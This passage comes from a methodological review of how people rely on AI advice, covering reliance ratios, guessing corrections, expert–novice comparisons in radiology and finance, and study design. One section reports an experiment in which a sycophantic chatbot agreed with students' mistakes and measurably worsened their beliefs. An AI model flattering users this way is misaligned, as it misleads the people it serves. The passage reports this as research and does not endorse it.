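| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | | 0 |
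| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | | 30 |

An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the 22 experiments, looks only at the last two steps. It counts all 70 raters in the top row as relying on the AI appropriately, although the AI changed none of their answers. Schemmer and colleagues leave that row unnamed and consider only cases in which exactly one of the two, rater or AI, started out right. From those cases they built two ratios:

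relative AI reliance = positive AI reliance ÷ (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = positive self-reliance ÷ (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong raters who accept the AI's correction when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right raters who keep their answer when the AI wrongly contradicts it. For the invented raters, relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 55 ÷ 70, or 79%.

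Recording initial answers removes informed raters from only one of the two ratios. The 40 raters who know the answer can't start out wrong, so relative AI reliance leaves them out, but they all count towards relative self-reliance. Of the 30 raters who start out right by luck, 15 keep their answer, so excluding the informed raters would lower relative self-reliance from 79% to 50%.

The ratios can also rest on very few answers. In *Knowing About Knowing*, raters answered logic questions in batches of six, and the AI gave misleading advice on two questions in each batch. A rater's relative self-reliance for a batch could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it was undefined if the rater started out wrong on both. Each question had four options, so the rater and the AI could choose different wrong answers. Neither ratio counts such cases, even if the rater then works out the right answer.

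### Finding out what a rater knows

An initial answer shows what a rater would have said, but not whether they knew it or were guessing. A confidence rating helps to separate the two. It can also reveal a false belief, which looks the same as an unlucky guess if the researcher records only the answer.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs with help from chatbots. One chatbot was sycophantic and tended to agree with the student's mistakes, while the other tended to correct them. Before and after using each chatbot, the students used a slider to rate 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), with 0 for unsure. This scale distinguishes a misinformed student, who might rate a false statement 80, from one who doesn't know and rates it 0.

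The students' average accuracy, weighted by confidence, was significantly lower after they used the sycophantic chatbot than after they used the other one. The number of statements they placed on the correct side of zero did not detectably differ, so a true-or-false test would not have detected the effect. The slider also gave the researchers a measure for an open-ended task, where the student has no single initial answer to record.

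A "don't know" option is a cruder way to identify people who are guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues let raters decline to answer questions about films. The option works best when wrong answers are penalized, because a rater who earns money for right answers and loses nothing for wrong ones should always guess. Even with a penalty, cautious raters will decline questions that bolder raters with the same knowledge attempt. The option also complicates the analysis, since a rater who says "don't know" and then adopts the AI's answer fits none of the eight combinations.

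A separate quiz can measure what raters already know without using the experiment's own questions. Bo and colleagues gave their students five multiple-choice questions on the basics of machine learning, with a confidence rating for each answer. They scored the quiz with the Brier score, which penalises people for being confident and wrong. The score is the sum, across all the options, of the squared difference between the rater's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). On a question with two options, giving the right option 90% scores 0.02, splitting the probability evenly scores 0.5, and giving the wrong option 90% scores 1.62.

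The students averaged 2.95 right answers out of five and a Brier score of 0.69. Students whose confidence matched that accuracy would have scored about 0.6 or less, so some were confidently wrong. This suited Bo and colleagues, who wanted novices with misconceptions. But a student can pass a quiz on the basics and still miss the faults in a particular program. The quiz results did not significantly predict what the students believed after using the chatbots, although a group of 24 could reveal only a strong relationship.

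Asking raters how much they know is even easier. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with the AI's advice visible from the start. The study measured what they already knew with only one question, "How familiar are you with assessing the prices of used cars?", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Self-reported familiarity had almost no relationship with deciding correctly (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.09).

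Knowledge of cars may still be useful. Everyone in the study had experience with used cars and the researchers excluded professionals, so the raters may have had similar knowledge. In the statistical model, raters' accuracy also varied hardly more than chance would produce over 16 decisions each. If raters barely differed in accuracy, even a perfect measure of their knowledge could not have predicted who would do better.

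Another problem with self-ratings is that people misjudge themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* examined this through the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. After the first six questions, each of 249 raters estimated how many they had got right. The researchers then compared raters who guessed too high, exactly right or too low.

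| Self-estimate | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Exactly right | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |

The researchers concluded that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. However, the raters were estimating how many of their final answers were right, and they gave those answers after seeing the AI's advice. Two raters might both believe they got four out of six right. If one accepts the AI's corrections and gets five, that rater counts as an underestimator. If the other rejects the corrections and gets two, that rater counts as an overestimator. They rated themselves the same but ended up in different groups because they used the advice differently.

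The table fits this explanation. People who merely trusted themselves too much should reject good advice but also be good at rejecting bad advice. The overestimators did badly at both, as one would expect of any group selected partly for getting few answers right. Overconfidence may still reduce reliance, but a researcher could show this only by asking about raters' ability before they see any advice.

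The same experiment tested a tutorial that gave raters feedback on their mistakes. Among the 87 raters who had misjudged their score and then took the tutorial, the average error in estimating it fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, although some of that improvement may be regression to the mean. A self-rating can therefore change within a single session, even if the person's knowledge changes much less.

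The remaining method is to have a randomly chosen control group answer the questions without AI, so that nobody in the main group has to answer first or rate their own knowledge. The control group's score on each question estimates what the main group would have scored without help. Liu and colleagues made this estimate from people who took their quiz alone. Researchers can't tell from a control group which raters in the main group knew the answer, so they can't calculate the ratios that Schemmer and colleagues defined. They also can't tell how much of the control group's score was luck.

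### Correcting for guesses

Suppose 63% of a group answers a true-or-false question correctly. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses at random, 26 people in 100 know it. The other 74 guess, and 37 of them are right, for a total of 63. So about 59% of the right answers (37 out of 63) are lucky guesses.

The general formula is

share who know = (share right − chance of a lucky guess) ÷ (1 − chance of a lucky guess).

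With four options instead of two, the chance of a lucky guess falls from a half to a quarter. The same score of 63% then means that about 51% of raters know the answer, and only a fifth of the right answers are lucky guesses. Questions with more options therefore make an initial answer better evidence of what a rater knows.

The correction applies only to the group. If 63 raters give the right initial answer to the true-or-false question, the formula estimates that 37 of them guessed, but it can't identify which ones. A researcher who labels all 63 as informed will be wrong about most of them.

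The calculation depends on the assumption that people either know or guess. Some people are instead sure of a wrong answer, and each of them cancels out someone who knows the right one. On a question with two options, the formula becomes

share who know = 2 × share right − 1 + share who firmly believe the wrong answer.

If 20% of the group are firmly wrong, a score of 63% means that 46% know the answer, and luck accounts for only 27% of the right answers. If 37% are firmly wrong, nobody is guessing and all 63% know it. The simple correction therefore gives the smallest possible share of informed raters, provided that nobody has partial knowledge. It can also give an impossible result. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates, which would mean that −17% of them knew the answer. A score that far below chance shows that some people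 hold false beliefs, but such beliefs can go unnoticed when the score is above chance.

False beliefs also affect relative AI reliance. In the example where 20% are firmly wrong, 37 people in 100 start with the wrong answer, 20 because they believe it and 17 because they guessed. Without a confidence rating, a researcher who sees one of them reject good advice can't tell whether that person was misinformed or was a stubborn guesser.

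Partial knowledge breaks the assumption in a different way, and the results in *More Isn't Always Better* can be used to check for it. Across its three subjects, raters' initial answers were right 64% of the time. If raters either knew the answer or guessed with even odds, they knew it 28% of the time and guessed it correctly 36% of the time. Raters who knew the answer would keep it when the AI was wrong. Those who guessed correctly would have no more reason to keep their answers than those who guessed incorrectly, so both groups should switch equally often when the AI disagrees. Under these assumptions, we can predict relative self-reliance from relative AI reliance. The table compares that prediction with the results for raters who saw one AI, and also shows what would happen if nobody knew any of the answers.

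| Subject | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance if 28% know | If nobody knows | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 67% | 41% | 49% |
| Reoffending | 36% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Dating | 42% | 76% | 58% | 56% |

The actual figures are all lower than they would be if 28% of raters were informed, and the dating figure is about what we would expect if none were. This is plausible, because nobody can know whether a stranger will reoffend or want a second date. Raters probably did slightly better than chance on many questions rather than knowing the answers to a few. The check is rough, since the 64% is an average over all subjects and the AI's mistakes may have fallen on questions that also misled people. But it suggests that the correction suits factual questions better than predictions, which are common in research on AI advice.

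### Telling good advice from bad

The two ratios from *More Isn't Always Better* can also show whether raters distinguished good advice from bad. On a two-option question, relative AI reliance is how often raters who initially disagree with the AI switch to its answer when it is right. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 100% gives how often they switch when it is wrong. With one AI, raters switched almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right: 51% versus 59% for income, 27% versus 36% for reoffending, and 44% versus 42% for dating.

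Showing raters several AIs changed how often they switched answers much more than how well they judged which answers were right. On the income questions with three AIs, raters who disagreed with a split panel switched to the majority's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. When the panel was unanimous, the figures rose to 90% and 79%.

Guo and colleagues built a framework that separates how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, mixes the two. The definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost points came from accepting the AI's mistakes,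 which looks like relying on it too much.

Their framework compares real raters with an imaginary rational one who sees the same information and chooses between the rater's own initial answer and the AI's. It uses four scores:

- The baseline is what the rational rater would get by always following the AI or always following the initial answers, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the best score that the rational rater could expect by choosing case by case.
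- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for a rational rater who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real one did.
- The last is the real rater's own score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so each is a share of what good case-by-case choices could add.

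Suppose a rater and an AI disagree on 20 two-option questions. The AI is right on 12 and the rater on 8, and a careful reader could work out which is right each time. The baseline is 12 and the benchmark is 20, a gap of 8. Ann follows the AI on 12 questions, which is the ideal number, but the AI is wrong on 4 of them, so she scores 12. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 8 out of 8 (100%). Ben follows the AI on 16 questions and scores 14. The best possible score when following it that often is 16, so his reliance loss is 4 out of 8 (50%) and his discrimination loss is 2 out of 8 (25%). Telling Ben to trust the AI less might help him, but it would not help Ann, because she already follows the AI the ideal number of times.

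Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of about the same ability. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than ones that raise or lower their trust in general.

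In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a rational rater would have gained little by considering people's initial answers, so no explanation could have made the team much better than the AI alone. A team can outperform its AI only if the person contributes something the AI lacks. Prior knowledge is therefore useful in studies of human-AI teams, whereas other studies screen it out.

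Without raters' initial answers, a researcher can see whether they follow right advice more often than wrong advice, but not why. In the used-car experiment, raters who saw only the AI's overall verdict followed it 68% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. For raters who also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, the figures were 77% and 65%. The extra information made raters follow the AI more often but did not make them noticeably better at choosing when to follow it. The gap of about 12 points in both groups might mean that raters found faults in the advice, but it might equally mean that they judged the price themselves and followed the AI when its verdict matched their own.

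Even when initial answers are recorded, the framework of Guo and colleagues leaves part of this problem unsolved. It treats a lucky guess and a known answer as the same kind of recommendation, so a rater can reduce their discrimination loss by knowing some answers and recognising that they know them, even if they are no better than anyone else at judging the AI's advice on the questions where they need it.

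## The case for comparing experts with novices

Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The samples were large, averaging 309 people, but in 45% of the experiments the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Half of the papers list lay participants or unfamiliar tasks as a limitation.

Novices suit research on scalable oversight, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen when a hospital buys diagnostic software. Doctors will use that software, just as loan officers will use AI to assess borrowers and analysts to choose investments. These people often know part of the answer before they see the AI's advice, and a study that screens out their knowledge can't show how they combine the two. Studies of this question therefore treat expertise as a variable, usually by giving experts and novices the same cases and the same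 advice.

Professionals also work under pressures that crowd workers don't face. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) using commercial AI software that marks suspicious spots. Two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that AI findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so a radiologist who disagrees with the software has to justify the disagreement.

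### Resisting wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked doctors in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays and short case histories. Of the doctors, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The researchers told some doctors that the suggestions came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, human experts wrote all of them.

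Wrong advice reduced accuracy about as much among radiologists as among the other doctors. Radiologists' diagnoses were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, compared with 38% for the other doctors. Radiologists seemed harder to mislead because 28% of them accepted the wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 42% of the other doctors, and 28% rejected it both times, compared with 17%. But they were also better at the task whatever the advice.

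These figures can also overstate accuracy when the advice was wrong, because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor then proposed a different wrong one. No doctor diagnosed the cases without advice, so the study can't distinguish radiologists who noticed an error in the advice from those who had already made the diagnosis from the X-ray.

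In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a clearer difference between levels of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast scans. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
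|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The group had only five members, but its 26-point lead over the inexperienced group when the advice was wrong is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate).

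Prior knowledge is a more likely explanation for the very experienced radiologists' advantage, since they may have known more of the answers. Without unaided ratings, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from judging the advice better. All three groups scored about 80% when the AI was right, but an inexperienced radiologist could reach that score by copying the suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the results describe how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and not how they work with a real product.

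Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists each read 20 scans twice, once with a real AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Three were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified specialists in brain imaging. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

The trainees were certain that these features were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The qualified radiologists went from 18 to 14, and the specialists stayed at 19. This is better evidence of resistance than the mammogram results, because the specialists and the trainees started from the same number. But each level had only three people, so one unusually suggestible trainee could have produced much of the difference.

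The trainees also gained the most when the AI was right. They went from finding 69% of real aneurysms to finding 100%, while the specialists went from 94% to 97%. If a hospital gave the software only to people who could resist its mistakes, those who most needed its help would not get it.

### Who benefits from AI

If novices generally gain more than experts, a hospital could use a doctor's experience to decide who should get AI assistance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using 140 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 conditions, with and without an AI's predictions. Their error was the distance between their estimate and the reference probability on a scale from 0 to 100, and the benefit of AI was how much that error fell.

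The benefit varied widely. The AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to divide the radiologists into a group predicted to benefit more and a group predicted to benefit less. The groups' average benefits were 0.07 and 0.09 points, so the prediction did not identify who would benefit more. A perfect prediction would have produced one group that gained 0.47 points on average and another that lost 0.36.

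The margins of error on the two predicted groups are about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still have a modest effect. The study also compared radiologists only with one another. It is good evidence against rationing AI by years of service within a radiology department, but it doesn't show whether radiologists and emergency doctors would benefit equally.

Skill was no better as a predictor, although a simpler analysis would have suggested otherwise. When Yu and colleagues measured both a radiologist's unaided error and the benefit of AI on the same X-rays, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of benefit. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they measured unaided error on one set of X-rays and the benefit on another.

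Luck causes the false relationship. A radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray alone will probably do better on it the second time, with or without AI, and the improvement will look like a benefit of the AI. One who made a lucky estimate will probably do worse. This mistake can occur in any study that records initial answers. A researcher who sorts raters by their initial scores and then measures their improvement on the same questions will find that the weakest raters improve most, even if the AI's advice is worthless.

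The AI's accuracy was a more useful predictor. Radiologists benefited more when its predictions were closer to the truth, both overall and for about half of the individual conditions.

An older study by Povyakalo and colleagues, described in *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, suggests that computer assistance can worsen the performance of the most skilled readers. It reanalysed data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most skilled readers' detection rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers used the same data to decide which readers were skilled and which cancers were difficult,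 so the result needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

Some reports describe who performs best with AI rather than who gains most from it. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that, after adjusting for scan type, junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior clinicians using AI. Senior clinicians may well have been more accurate without AI too, so this result doesn't show that they made better use of it.

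### Discounting good advice

A person who gives all advice little weight will reject many of the AI's mistakes and many of its corrections. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, observed this among people who considered themselves good with money. Participants recruited online made eight decisions on topics such as pensions, credit cards and estate planning. Each decision had four or five options, two good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response and could then change their choice.

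The AI advised one group on every decision. It withheld advice from the other group on two decisions in the middle of the session, a practice called abstention. On the last two decisions, it advised both groups and always recommended one of the good options.

| Results on the last two decisions | Started with a good option | Accepted the AI's advice | Finished with a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
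| Self-rated experts, AI always advised | 65% | 38% | 78% |
| Self-rated experts, AI sometimes abstained | 71% | 53% | 87% |
| Others, AI always advised | 61% | 73% | 90% |
| Others, AI sometimes abstained | 60% | 68% | 85% |

When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts started slightly ahead of everyone else but finished 12 points behind, because they rejected advice that would have helped them. In a study where the AI was usually wrong, rejecting its advice would have made them look vigilant.

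Abstention seems to have made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice later. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that judging one recommendation after another is tiring for people who trust their own opinion, and that an occasional break helps. Self-rated experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort, but they rated their effort after making all their decisions, so the ratings can't establish what caused the change.

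Trained professionals don't always discount advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people who worked in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI's predictions on screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the estimates.

In their second estimates, people gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate a weight of 0.55. This pull towards a number someone has just seen is called anchoring. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. The AI's predictions reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

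Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, someone who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it was associated with larger errors in these cases.

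The 7% is hard to interpret as a measure of how easily wrong advice misleads experts. The 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the person had already been wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice could overturn a correct judgement. On the other hand, someone who first estimated 26% could easily say 24% two weeks later without any AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

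More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1 in a similar way to the weight of advice, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Only two people were in the lowest band. The analysis also combined good and bad predictions, so the experienced participants may have been rejecting errors, discounting useful advice, or both.

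### Assigning experts and novices to groups

An experiment can include both experts and novices without obscuring the AI's effect if the researcher stratifies the sample. This means grouping raters into strata by level of expertise, then randomly assigning the raters in each stratum to the different versions of the experiment.

Researchers have to measure expertise before participants see the AI, because advice can change how people perform and how competent they feel. *Knowing About Knowing* collected self-estimates after the advice, so the advice could have changed them. A short questionnaire or test at the start avoids this problem.

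Researchers also need to fix the boundaries between strata before they see any results. Wolczynski and colleagues counted the top 30% of participants on a self-rating scale as experts and found that abstention affected them differently from everyone else. When they tried other boundaries, the difference was statistically significant with the two higher ones but not with the two lower ones. They argue that abstention helps only people who feel genuinely expert. That may be true, but a researcher free to choose the boundary afterwards could have reported either result.

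Randomising within strata matters most when experts are scarce. If a study has ten experts and tosses a coin for each, there is a 34% chance of a split of seven to three or worse. To prevent this, the researcher can assign the experts in batches of four, randomly choosing two in each batch to receive the AI's advice, and do the same for novices. Wolczynski and colleagues stratified their assignment by a single question about financial knowledge, and the self-rated experts split almost evenly, with 60 in the abstention group and 55 in the other.

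Alongside 400 members of the general public, the researchers recruited 100 people who had a trading account and made or shared their household's financial decisions, and 100 who had little or no involvement in such decisions. Adding extra people from both ends of the scale makes a difference between experts and novices easier to detect, but averages for the whole sample then describe no real population unless the researchers reweight them.

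### Testing the difference between groups

The correct way to check whether an effect differs between experts and novices is to test the interaction, which is the difference between the effects in the two groups. Researchers often analyse the groups separately instead, and conclude that they differ because the effect is statistically significant in only one. But one effect can be significant and the other not, even when the two are almost the same size.

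Gaube and colleagues analysed their two groups separately, as they had announced in advance. Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points higher on a seven-point scale when it supposedly came from a human instead of an AI (standard error 0.15). For the other doctors, the difference was 0.22 points (standard error 0.16). Only the radiologists' difference was statistically significant, and Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists were averse to AI advice and the other doctors were not.

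The interaction can be calculated from these figures:

difference between the effects = 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31

standard error of the difference = √(0.15² + 0.16²) = 0.22

The difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, and it would need to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. The results are compatible with radiologists being much more averse to AI advice than other doctors, or slightly less. (The aversion was in any case only an attitude, since the supposed source of the advice had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses.)

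The same calculation supports another of the paper's findings. Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 points lower than right advice, and the other doctors rated it 0.40 points lower, with a standard error of 0.12 for each. The difference of 0.60 is 3.5 times its standard error, so radiologists were better at telling good advice from bad, at least in their ratings.

Kim and colleagues also tested each level of experience separately. False alarms from the AI significantly changed the trainees' ratings (p = 0.002) but not the specialists' (p = 0.59). A test of whether this effect differed between the groups would have to account for each group's 30 readings coming from only three people, who may each have consistently trusted or doubted the AI. To learn about experts in general, a researcher needs to recruit more of them, since showing the same few people extra scans helps much less.

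Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect. Suppose that a warning label makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, by 20 percentage points among novices and 10 among experts. If half of the raters are experts, the average effect is 15 points and the interaction is 10. Each rater makes one decision, half of the raters see the label, and roughly half follow the advice, which gives the outcome a standard deviation of about 0.5. With N raters in total, the standard errors are

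average effect: 2 × 0.5 ÷ √N = 1 ÷ √N

interaction: 4 × 0.5 ÷ √N = 2 ÷ √N

The standard error of the interaction is twice as large because each group's effect is estimated from only half of the raters, and the difference between the two effects includes the uncertainty in both. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true value has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting the average effect therefore requires N = (2.8 ÷ 0.15)², or about 350 raters. Detecting the interaction requires N = (5.6 ÷ 0.10)², or about 3,140, nine times as many. If only a quarter of the raters are experts, the number rises to about 4,180.

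None of the medical studies is close to this size, although repeated decisions by the same person partly make up for this. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their interaction directly with 455 participants and found it significant (p = 0.027). But if the true interaction is as large as they estimated, a new study of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant interaction again.

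### Four measures of expertise

Job title, years of experience, test scores and felt expertise can each rank the same people differently. A trainee who reads chest X-rays every day may beat a senior colleague who rarely sees one, while feeling less sure of the answers. The meaning of "novice" also varies between studies. Gaube and colleagues used it for practising doctors, Kim and colleagues for trainee radiologists, and Wolczynski and colleagues for members of the public with ordinary confidence about money.

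Job titles are easy to check, but people with the same title can vary widely in ability. Among the radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues, 13% diagnosed all eight cases correctly and 3% got half or fewer right. More than two-thirds were between 25 and 34 years old, so many were early in their careers.

In this study, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but years of experience did not significantly predict which radiologists would always accept wrong advice. Experience can therefore improve a person's diagnoses without making them noticeably better at handling an AI's mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict who would benefit from AI either.

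A test score measures ability more directly, but a short test is unreliable. With only two questions, a lucky guess can move someone from the bottom score to the middle one.

Felt expertise may have little to do with ability. Wolczynski and colleagues measured felt expertise by asking participants how well three statements described them, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment." Across the eight decisions, the self-rated experts' confidence in their initial choices averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 52 for everyone else. Yet they chose a good option only slightly more often, 73% of the time compared with 70%.

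Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that the effect of abstention depends on how competent people believe they are, not on how competent they actually are. They base this on a second analysis, which replaced self-ratings with the share of good initial choices and found no significant interaction. But the estimates were very imprecise. When they measured competence by the first two decisions, the results were compatible both with no interaction and with one as large as the interaction for self-ratings. Their data show that felt expertise matters, but not whether actual competence does too.

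These differences may explain some of the conflict between studies. Confidence can make people reject good and bad advice alike, whereas skill should help them tell the two apart. A sample of confident people with average skill will therefore discount good advice, as the self-rated experts did. The specialists who read brain scans for Kim and colleagues had years of relevant training, and resisted false alarms without missing more real aneurysms. Researchers could record each rater's job title, experience, test score and self-rated expertise to find out which predicts the use of advice, provided that the sample is large enough to separate their effects.

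### When a comparison shows what knowledge does

Even a large, well-stratified study can't show that knowledge causes experts to treat advice differently from novices. Random assignment within strata shows how the AI affects each group, but researchers can't randomly assign people to become radiologists. Radiologists chose a different specialty from other doctors, do different daily work, are accountable for different mistakes and may have used different software. Any of these differences could change how they respond to advice.

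Researchers can adjust statistically only for differences they have measured. Gaube and colleagues adjusted for factors including gender, years of practice, and knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, but they could not adjust for unrecorded characteristics, such as how often a doctor's colleagues had been wrong in the past.

Researchers can instead assign the knowledge itself. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*, did this with people who were not experts in lending. Participants invested money in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market with help from an AI assistant. Some were given access to domain knowledge that experts had identified as useful for the decision. These participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their investments did no better overall.

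The researchers controlled who had access to the knowledge, so career, age and professional responsibility can't easily explain the difference in reliance. The result still may not apply to experienced lenders. Reading an expert's notes during a task differs from learning from years of bad loans, and the notes may have encouraged people to check the assistant regardless of what the notes said.

Knowing about lending in general also differs from already knowing whether a particular borrower will repay. To isolate the effect of prior knowledge, a researcher could teach each rater the facts behind a randomly chosen half of the questions, then provide AI advice on all of them. Each rater would be informed about some questions and uninformed about others, while their training, confidence and attitude to AI stayed the same.

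## Does asking first change how people respond to the AI?

Researchers can ask raters what they know before or after the AI gives its advice. Asking first may change how raters treat the advice, but if they are asked afterwards, their answers may include what the AI has just taught them.

### Thinking it through or digging in

Answering before seeing the AI's advice could affect raters in two ways. It may make them work through the question, which gives them something to check the advice against. They should then reject more of the AI's mistakes while still accepting its good corrections. Alternatively, answering first may commit them to a view that they go on to defend. Changing their answer would mean reopening a finished task and admitting an error, so they would reject mistakes and good corrections alike.

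Both accounts predict less overreliance, so an experiment in which the AI is always wrong can't distinguish between them. Researchers also need to test cases where the AI is right.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. The 199 raters looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some raters saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

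| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance by 16 points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so these raters must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for raters who saw the suggestion at once. This loss of about 5 points offset most of the 19-point gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

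These results combine all three designs, so they don't show the effect of giving an initial answer by itself. One design had raters wait 30 seconds without committing to an answer. If waiting worked as well as answering first, the benefit would more likely come from having time to think than from committing to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, but each had too few raters to rule such differences out.

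Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

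Those eight made 10,560 judgements and revised only 70. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time. The revisions raised their agreement with it by about 0.6 percentage points, to 89%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with the AI on 91% of findings. If the two groups would have made similar diagnoses without help, the AI moved people several times as far when they saw its output first. (Agreement was high in both groups because most findings are absent from most X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of radiologists who saw the flags from the start also reported it, compared with 65% of those who answered first.)

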